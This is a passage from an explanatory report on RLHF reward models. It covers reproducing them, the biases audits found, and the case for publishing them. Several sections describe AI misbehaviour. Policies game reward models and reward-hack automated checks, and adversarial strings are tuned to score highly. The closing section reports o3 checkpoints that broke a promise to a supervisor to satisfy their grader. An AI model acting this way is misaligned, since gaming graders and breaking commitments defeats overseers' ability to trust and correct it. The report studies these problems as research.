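| Size of reward model | Accuracy on human choices | Spread of accuracy across seeds | Spread of mean score across seeds | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 0.2 points | 0.94 | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 0.3 points | 2.39 | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 0.4 points | 1.55 | 76.7% |

The spreads are standard deviations. Accuracy hardly depended on the random seed, but the average score did. This is expected, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Comparing how a rebuilt reward model ranks answers is therefore a better check than comparing its scores.

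As OpenAI had reported, larger policies won more often against the human-written summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. The two larger policies also beat OpenAI's published 1.3-billion-parameter model. These results support the method, but the judge was GPT-3.5, which may favour long summaries, and those two policies were at least twice as large as OpenAI's model.

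Two of the runs with the smallest model failed. They ended 50 and 85 nats from the starting policy and earned a higher total reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy had learned to run words together without spaces. A team that tried only one seed could easily have concluded that the method does not work at this size.

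Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, some of which they had to infer. They made "an educated guess" that OpenAI went through its prompts repeatedly, because it trained on a million samples but had far fewer prompts. They also suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to summaries with no end marker. Huang and colleagues published 36 checkpoints with training logs, covering every size, stage and seed, including the failed runs. This lets others examine overoptimised policies without producing their own.

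### The same data can give a different reward model

Matching accuracy is weak evidence that a rebuilt reward model will train policies the way the original did. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models on the same data for each of several tasks and sizes. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five copies five times. To make the scores comparable, they added a small penalty on

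( r(x, y_c) + r(x, y_r) )²

which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero and so removes the free constant.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples of the same kind. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. They disagreed more when a policy trained against one of them, because the policy moved towards answers unlike those in the preference data.

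Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely than those from different runs. Rebuilding a reward model therefore requires the exact starting checkpoint, not just a language model of the same design and size. For the same reason, preference pairs cannot fully replace missing weights. They let others build a reward model of similar accuracy, but not necessarily one that would have produced the same assistant.

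### Small differences in software

The same weights can give different scores in different software. Skywork lists two scores for the correct answer to the apples problem, 23.0 from the Transformers library and 23.125 from SGLang, a program for scoring large numbers of answers.

The rounding steps of the 16-bit format grow with the score. Neighbouring values are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, but 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, so high scores are rounded most coarsely. If two good answers score around 20 and are one step apart, switching libraries could reverse their order. The Bradley–Terry model implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer only 53 per cent of the time at that gap, so a single reversal does little harm. Over hundreds of thousands of prompts, however, using different libraries would produce slightly different training sets.

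Mistakes in handling the text change a reward model's score more than rounding does. Huang and colleagues print a reward model's output at every token of one summary. The output is 0.65 at the end marker, where the score is valid, 0.24 one token earlier, and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Their program finds the end marker by taking the token before the first padding token (filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long). Many programs use the same token for padding and for the end of the text, and with that setup the rule would pick the token before the end marker and return 0.24. By comparison, padding on the left instead of the right changed their largest model's average score by only 0.0005.

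In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can grow, because a changed answer alters the next update, which then alters later answers. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) reports an extreme example from finance, in which PPO trained a network to choose investments. Repeated runs with the same settings, seed and hardware ended with returns between 83 per cent below and 307 per cent above the benchmark. This spread covered 70 per cent of the range across 100 different seeds. The paper suggests that differences in the last digits of a score compound over training, but it does not measure this.

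Language models may be less erratic from one training run to the next. When Glass, Tucker and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning condition five times, the share of harmful requests that the model refused had a standard deviation of 0.011, or about one of the 100 prompts tested. The comparison is loose, since an average over many answers can stay stable while the individual answers change.

Chang and colleagues had a related problem with Rufus-Air, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The program that generates the answers and the program that updates the weights can send the same token through different subnetworks. The team therefore recorded the subnetworks used during generation and used the same ones in training. A rerun without this step would be a different experiment, even with the same reward model and prompts.

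### Changing the reward model and nothing else

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a large-scale substitution experiment. The researchers trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same RLHF recipe. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored best on Arena-Hard after a correction for style. When they used the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy's score depended heavily on whether they applied that correction, because the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves showed. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

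The growth in length can also be traced to the reward model, because the rest of the recipe, including the prompts and the algorithm, stayed the same. The experiment does not identify what in the small reward model favoured length. Researchers would have to look inside it to find out.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to edit the weights of a reward model's scoring layer to make the model harder to exploit. The method needs those weights and the layer's input vectors, so it does not work on closed reward models or on generative ones that compare pairs. The researchers tested the edited reward models directly but trained no policies with them, so they did not test whether the edits change a policy's behaviour.

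Swapping reward models can also mislead if the policy would have improved under almost any reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) examined earlier findings that some language models get better at reasoning even when the training rewards are noisy or random. The findings held only where the model was already well suited to the task. In those cases, two models improved on some tasks with random rewards, although accurate rewards always worked best. Even if a result holds with a different reward model, then, a researcher needs a run with random scores to show that the content of the reward mattered.

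### One scorer for many studies

A free, accurate reward model that fits on one processor is a convenient research tool, even for studies that are not about reward models. Glass, Tucker and colleagues used one in such a study, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026). Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or removing a direction in its internal vectors. The researchers built such changes into the weights of five instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to stop the models refusing harmful requests or to make their answers shorter. They then checked whether ordinary further training would undo the changes.

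One form of further training was PPO for about 420 steps, with prompts from HH-RLHF and scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the models refused 90 per cent of harmful requests before steering, 6 per cent after steering and 7 per cent after PPO. Supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset raised the refusal rate to 61 per cent. Glass and colleagues warn against treating these results as a comparison of the two training methods, because the data and settings also differed.

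The team scored all five models with one public reward model, so it could judge them by the same standard without building its own. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test on a sixth model. The shared scorer also made a control easy to run. When the team gave unsteered models the same PPO training, their brief answers averaged 95.9 tokens, compared with 59.4 for the steered models, so PPO alone does not explain the short answers.

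The same reward model does not affect every policy equally. Skywork built this reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is one of the five models in the study. The three Llama models kept all of the steering effect on refusals after PPO, while Qwen3-14B kept 98 per cent and SOLAR-10.7B kept 89 per cent. The Llama models' shared lineage with the reward model might partly explain the difference, but the researchers also used a different version of the steering method for the two non-Llama models, so the results cannot settle this.

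The study also leaves open whether another reward model would have restored the refusals. Skywork's model is good at distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones, so it is probably not the main reason refusals stayed rare. Only about one prompt in a thousand worked against the steering, and the steered models refused so seldom that PPO had few refusals to reinforce. A larger share of harmful prompts might well have changed the outcome.

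If a whole field relies on one scorer, researchers can mistake that scorer's weaknesses for facts about reinforcement learning. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with several rewards while keeping the prompts, settings and amount of training fixed. One reward was the Skywork model that Glass and colleagues used. The others used written rubrics, a language model's overall mark for the answer, or both, in one case with checking programs added.

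| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork's reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubrics alone | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubrics, overall mark and checkers | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

IFEval and IFBench test whether answers obey exact instructions, and WritingBench tests writing. All three rewards improved writing by similar amounts. Training with Skywork's reward model slightly lowered the policy's IFEval score, while training with the rubrics raised it by more than seven points. A researcher who had only Skywork's model might have concluded that this kind of training does not help with exact instructions.

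The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Skywork. Weng and colleagues multiply each answer's advantage by six and do not divide by the group's standard deviation. This suits their own reward, which always lies between 0 and 1, but Skywork's scores are unbounded and would produce far larger updates unless they were rescaled first.

### When the reward is published as text

Weng and colleagues' own reward involves no specially trained reward model. For each prompt, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted criteria, and a smaller model writes short programs to check exact requirements such as a word limit. During training, a general language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion (1 for yes, 0.5 for partly, 0 for no) and also gives the whole answer a mark out of 10. If s_r is the weighted average over the criteria, s_c the share of checks passed and s_g the overall mark divided by 10, the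 reward is

R = ( s_r + s_c + α · s_g ) / ( 2 + α )

Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third. Its weighted score, s_r, is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. If the answer also passes one of two checks and gets 7 out of 10 overall, its reward is 0.62 when α is 1. α falls to 0 over 800 training steps, and the same answer then earns 0.58. Anyone repeating the training therefore needs the schedule for α as well as the rubrics.

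Weng and colleagues plan to provide the training prompts, along with rubrics and checkers for the prompts of two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They hope to release the complete code for building rubrics, computing rewards and training policies later. Until then, an outsider could repeat the benchmark scoring after writing some code of their own. To repeat the training, they would also need rubrics for about 13,000 training prompts. GPT-5 generates these with some randomness, so a second set would differ from the first. The team used a date-stamped version of GPT-5 that OpenAI could retire, as it did gpt-4-1106-preview.

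An open model might be able to replace GPT-5 with little loss in accuracy. When the team had the open model Qwen3.5-397B write the rubrics instead, the full reward's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 85.1 to 84.5, and the score with the rubrics alone fell from 77.0 to 75.0. The team did not train a policy with the new rubrics because running such a large model was too expensive.

The choice of grader made a bigger difference. The full reward scored 85.1 with Qwen3.5-35B as the grader and 78.1 with the older Qwen3-30B. When the same two models gave only an overall mark, without rubrics or checkers, they scored 80.0 and 66.3. Adding the rubrics and checkers roughly halved the gap between the graders, from 13.7 points to 7.0. A published rubric determines the reward only if the grader's weights and settings are fixed too. Even then the marks can vary slightly, because the graders sample their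 judgements at random.

The checkers are the closest to exactly repeatable, because they are ordinary programs that return the same result on any computer. However, they cover only surface features such as length, format and required words.

Researchers can trace a policy's behavior to written rubrics more easily than to a file of weights. If a policy starts to end every answer with a list of next steps, a researcher can search the rubrics for criteria that reward this. The overall mark isn't based on such criteria, and it supplies a third of the reward at the start of training, or half when a prompt has no checkers.

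## What inspection has revealed and whether reward models should be published

Anyone who has a reward model's weights can score as many answers as they like and examine the vectors behind the scores, though they can't search the weights for a phrase as they could a written rubric. University researchers have used both methods on released reward models and found preferences that the developers probably never intended.

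### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Scoring every token is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers, and the researchers don't have to guess in advance which answers might be revealing.

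One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data, but their rankings were very different. The Gemma-based model scored forms of "love" highest, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Most of the Llama-based model's lowest scores went to fragments of program code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals".

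Christian and colleagues suspect that safety training caused this. The names of minority groups appear often in the offensive answers that annotators reject, so a reward model may learn to score the names themselves low, even in harmless contexts. The explanation is plausible, but developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to check it.

The researchers compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The ranking drew on 1.8 million choices by 12,515 people about more than 7,000 items. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model put a random pair of items in the same order as the human ranking about 65 per cent of the time, and two reward models agreed about 78 per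 cent of the time. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The site's visitors are volunteers and don't represent any population, so small differences in rank mean little. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Changing the question to "the worst thing ever" did not simply reverse the order, because code fragments still scored low and evasive answers such as "depends" still scored high. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and did so in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing. Much of this effect arose because common words tend to be more positive. After the researchers controlled for positivity, the effect remained in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst".

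Developers train reward models on whole answers, so a single token is an unusual input and some of the extreme scores may be accidents. The score for a single word also doesn't show how that word would affect the score of a careful paragraph.

### Values that come from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' lists of words about agency (a person's own goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends") in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models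 had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Because these were other people's models and might have differed in many ways, the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data, loss and settings. On 77,000 of Skywork's earlier preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. On another dataset, about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But reward models based on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma models kept a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

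To trace the difference further back, the researchers compared the language models directly. They used the same idea as the implicit reward in DPO and treated Llama as if someone had made it by training Gemma. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a word then gives the reward that such training would have used. The raw ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

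½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. A word with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 scores 0.44. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a far larger ratio but scores only about 3.5 billionths. By this measure, the word that most distinguished Llama from Gemma was "Freedom". "Love" was second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the researchers tested.

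In 2023, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* listed the unexamined presumptions behind RLHF, including that a reward model contains only the preferences in the data collected for it. The controlled experiment contradicts this, so a developer who publishes the preference pairs but not the weights reveals only some of the reward model's preferences.

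### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

Length was the first stylistic bias to attract much attention. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that longer answers tended to get higher scores. Later studies added other surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text, and the tests in *BiasReducer* (2026) also cover emoji, an assertive tone and appeals to authority.

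In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether these problems persist in good reward models. They examined three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one from Ai2, and an older one built on the small language model DeBERTa. For the length test, they took a set of school mathematics problems and collected a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length to each (184 and 171 words on average), then had a language model pad the correct one to 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. The DeBERTa model preferred it more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and preferred it less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

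All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" made the models rank it above a wrong one 22.6 per cent less often on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher.

In another test, the user's question included a suggested answer. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

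| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The ideal figures would be 0 and 100 per cent. Of Skywork's two eight-billion-parameter models, the Llama-based one scores higher on RewardBench 2, but the Qwen-based one did better on both parts of this test.

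With the weights, Fein and colleagues could also attempt a repair. To correct for hedging, they averaged the final vectors of hedged answers and of direct ones, and took the direction p from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every vector h before scoring. Since the score is u · h, the corrected score is

r′ = u · h − (p · h)(u · p)

An answer's score thus changes according to how far its vector points in the hedging direction. Corrections of this kind reduced the biases for length and hedging, and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1 per cent. They did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user. Any correction that made a model agree less with wrong suggestions had drawbacks, such as making it agree less with correct ones.

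The team also found that scores depend slightly on which language model's writing an answer resembles. For each reward model, they correlated the score with how typical the answer was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that this bias could spread through shared preference datasets and may partly explain why reward models work better on policies of their own lineage.

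### Which biases reach the assistant

A bias in a reward model affects users only if training passes it on to the policy. There is much less evidence that this happens than that the biases exist.

| Bias | Reward models that have it | Effect on policies trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores for names of minority groups | Several of the ten in the one-word study | No test |
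| Agency or communion words | Those based on Llama and Gemma | No test, though the base models lean the same way |
| Higher scores for longer answers | Mainly older or smaller ones | Yes: answers grew longer when NVIDIA used a 7-billion-parameter reward model |
| Lower scores for hedged answers | All five in Fein and colleagues' study | None in ordinary training, but confidence rose with a length penalty |
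| Agreement with users' mistakes | All five | No test that isolates it |
| Preference for certain models' writing | All five | No test |

Christian and colleagues argue that the agency and communion bias will matter in practice because a policy moves towards the highest-scoring answers, which is where the two families differ. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not train a policy to test it. The KL penalty or later training stages could weaken the effect.

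The entry on hedging comes from *Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026). They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against Skywork's Llama-based reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four runs for each value of λ.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
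| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training with the length penalty made the policy more confident and less accurate. Training without it left confidence and accuracy unchanged, even though this reward model scores hedged answers lower. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty leads the policy to drop hedges to save words, and the reward model then scores the answers higher. They call this bias substitution, because correcting for one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

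The penalty was severe. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered an answer's score by 8 points, and under the Bradley–Terry assumption an 8-point gap means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.97 per cent of the time. Milder penalties may do less harm. Some of the drop in accuracy could also have come from having less room to reason rather than from hedging less, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change.

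Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction worked. They constructed four cases that had the same reward model, correction and test results but different starting models for the policy. After training, one policy improved cleanly, one improved but picked up a new bias, one swapped the old bias for a new one without improving, and one got worse. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting models of different lineages, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) in the answers. Outsiders can therefore find a fault using only the reward model's weights, but they also need a policy to learn whether the fault matters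 or whether a repair has worked.

### Cheaper alignment for others

People who favour publishing reward models argue that it would make alignment cheaper for everyone else, let more people find faults, and let the public see whose values an assistant learned, while adding little to what AI can do. Training a good reward model can take months of annotation, most of which a developer can skip by downloading one. Supporters also expect the publisher to gain, because outside experts could contribute judgements that ordinary annotators cannot make, such as whether a proof is sound or a haiku has the right number of syllables. And since users prefer assistants trained on feedback, cheap reward models would give developers less reason to release assistants without that training.

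The saving is smaller for a developer whose policy has a different lineage, and an inexperienced team may train for too long and end up with a worse assistant. But most reward models probably stay private because of a commercial objection. A rival could use a published one to label answers from its own policy, copying years of paid judgements for the price of some computing time. Supporters of publication reply that the company would still have its computing power, engineers and other data.

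That reply is most convincing for companies that earn their money elsewhere. NVIDIA benefits when more people train models because it sells the chips they use, yet even NVIDIA left the reward model out of its October 2026 release. The hoped-for exchange with outsiders has also been rather one-sided. Skywork built on public preference data but appears to have kept its improved version private.

### More people looking for faults

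Lambert, Gilbert and Zick point out that outsiders can test a closed chatbot by talking to it but cannot test a private reward model, which its developer may reuse to train the next assistant. They suggest comparing the scores of harmful and neutral texts, and searching for odd strings with unexpectedly high or low scores. The best-supported argument for publishing reward models is that it allows such tests. The Oxford and Stanford audits used much the same methods, and neither would have been possible without public weights.

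The same access helps people who want to exploit the faults. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers longer than one token by repeatedly swapping tokens, guided by the reward model's gradients. For the Gemma-based model that favoured "love", they found that "LIFE" with formatting marks and a full stop scored 9.4 as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, about twice as much as any single token. If websites or AI developers used a known reward model to filter or rank text, writers could tune their text to it, much as they now do for search engines. A developer could also tune a model to do well on any test scored by the same reward model.

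One proposal is to publish one reward model for training and keep another hidden for testing. This works only if the two have different faults, which requires different starting models and different data. Outsiders still cannot audit the hidden model. Every score its owner reports also reveals a little about it, so people who submit many texts can gradually learn how to get high scores from it. The owner could limit both problems by replacing the hidden model regularly and publishing the old one each time.

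Keeping a reward model's weights secret gives less protection than it seems to, because a policy in reinforcement learning can find the model's weaknesses from its scores alone.

A popular reward model could also spread its faults to many assistants. If hundreds of developers trained against the same one, their assistants might all sound too sure of themselves. The concern is realistic because so many open reward models already share a few starting models and datasets. But private reward models have faults too, and fewer people can notice them. Small developers who cannot download a reward model may all turn to the same general-purpose judge instead. The risk of shared faults is therefore a better argument for publishing reward models with varied origins than for publishing none.

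### Seeing whose values an assistant learned

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue that developers should tell users which preferences an assistant was meant to have, and that a public reward model would let others check. A charter like the one behind Apertus is easier for the public to read than a file of weights, but it states what the developers intended, while a reward model determines what training actually rewarded. For example, several reward models give low scores to the names of minority groups, though no developer would write that into a charter.

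Publishing a reward model lets the public see its values but gives them no say in those values. Each score also combines the judgements of people who may have disagreed, and an outsider would need each annotator's labels to see where they did, because the weights do not show it. The reward model is only one of several influences on a current assistant, so an outsider who finds a value in the reward model still has to check whether it also appears in the assistant's behaviour.

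### Little added capability, and the risk of misuse

Supporters of publication say that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a reward model only helps to bring them out. They therefore consider publishing a reward model much safer than publishing a powerful base model.

The claim that publishing reward models adds little risk is hard to reconcile with the promise of cheaper and better assistants. A reward model that greatly improves a policy's answers, as NVIDIA's did on Arena Hard, makes that policy much more useful, including to users with bad intentions. Both claims can hold only if a reward model can make a policy more useful without giving it much new knowledge. This seems right for a general chat reward model, which can teach a policy to give clear, complete answers but transfers few facts that the policy did not already have. It is less clear for a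 reward model trained on expert judgements in a dangerous field, because that model could guide a policy towards answers it would otherwise rarely produce.

A more direct misuse is to train a policy towards low scores, which once happened by accident. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a code change had reversed the sign of the reward while they were training GPT-2 on human feedback. Reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write such text whatever the prompt. The team was asleep during the training and found the problem only after it had finished.

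A reward model that recognises harmful text can therefore be used to train a policy to produce it. But publishing one adds little risk, because people who want a harmful assistant have easier methods. Glass and colleagues, for example, removed most refusals by editing the weights of open instruct models, without using a reward model. Training on reversed preferences can also damage a policy's other abilities, as it did in Malik and colleagues' experiments.

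The risk of publishing an ordinary chat reward model seems small compared with the risk of publishing the instruct model itself, which many developers already accept. If a reward model has learned from specialised dangerous material, its developer has good reason to keep it private or to train a public version without that material.

### Are reward models still important enough to publish?

Developers still train against reward models, but mostly to judge open-ended answers that no program can check, a narrower job than before. In 2026, NVIDIA, GLM-5's developers and Amazon's Rufus-Air team all trained against them, and researchers such as Lamparth and colleagues kept using Skywork's models as a standard instrument. The Apertus team, however, switched to prompted judges, and Weng and colleagues had better results with rubrics on exact instructions. This evidence only partly supports the objection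 that the debate over publishing reward models is out of date because developers can now use DPO, verifiers and LLM judges instead.

The alternatives have similar faults, and some are harder to inspect. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick noted in 2023 that DPO leaves no separate reward model to examine, which makes the values in the process more opaque. They also noted that a process with fewer steps has fewer places to go wrong. The preference pairs can still teach shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined datasets in which one language model writes the chosen answers and another the rejected ones. For pairs of Qwen and Gemma models, a policy could easily tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones by length alone. Answers from pairs of OLMo 2 models did not differ consistently in length, but formatting such as bold text and hash marks could still identify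 which model wrote them.

Verifiers have weaknesses too. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples of models passing automated checks without doing the task. A developer who wants outsiders to understand how an assistant was rewarded therefore has to publish the preference pairs, rubrics, judging prompts and checking programs as well as the reward model.

### Models that work for their grader

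A published reward model might also teach future language models what their graders reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how much such knowledge matters, using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents which said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The first copy should be more honest than the second if the model follows its developers' wishes, and less honest if it follows the grader.

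In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that was hard to finish without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, the late one far more strongly. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless coding style choices. Over the run, beliefs about the grader increasingly affected the code, while beliefs about users, leadership and European law, when tested against each other, had about the same effect as before. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the method assumes that the invented documents changed only the intended beliefs.

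Publishing reward models could be risky because model cards and audits might end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn what earns a high score and aim for it. The study by Højmark and colleagues gives only weak support for this worry, because it did not test published weights. In its style experiments, each model was also trained on about 20 million tokens of documents written to instil a belief, far more than a few model cards contain. The risk also comes more from readable descriptions than from weights. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which documents about what reward models score highly led a language model to behave accordingly. Charters, rubrics and audits are documents of this kind, and developers could filter them out of training data.

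Keeping graders private would not prevent the problem either, since it arose in o3, whose graders OpenAI had not published. An open reward model could make the tendency easier to study. Researchers could train a policy against it, save checkpoints, and repeat the experiment with a grader whose real preferences they can measure.
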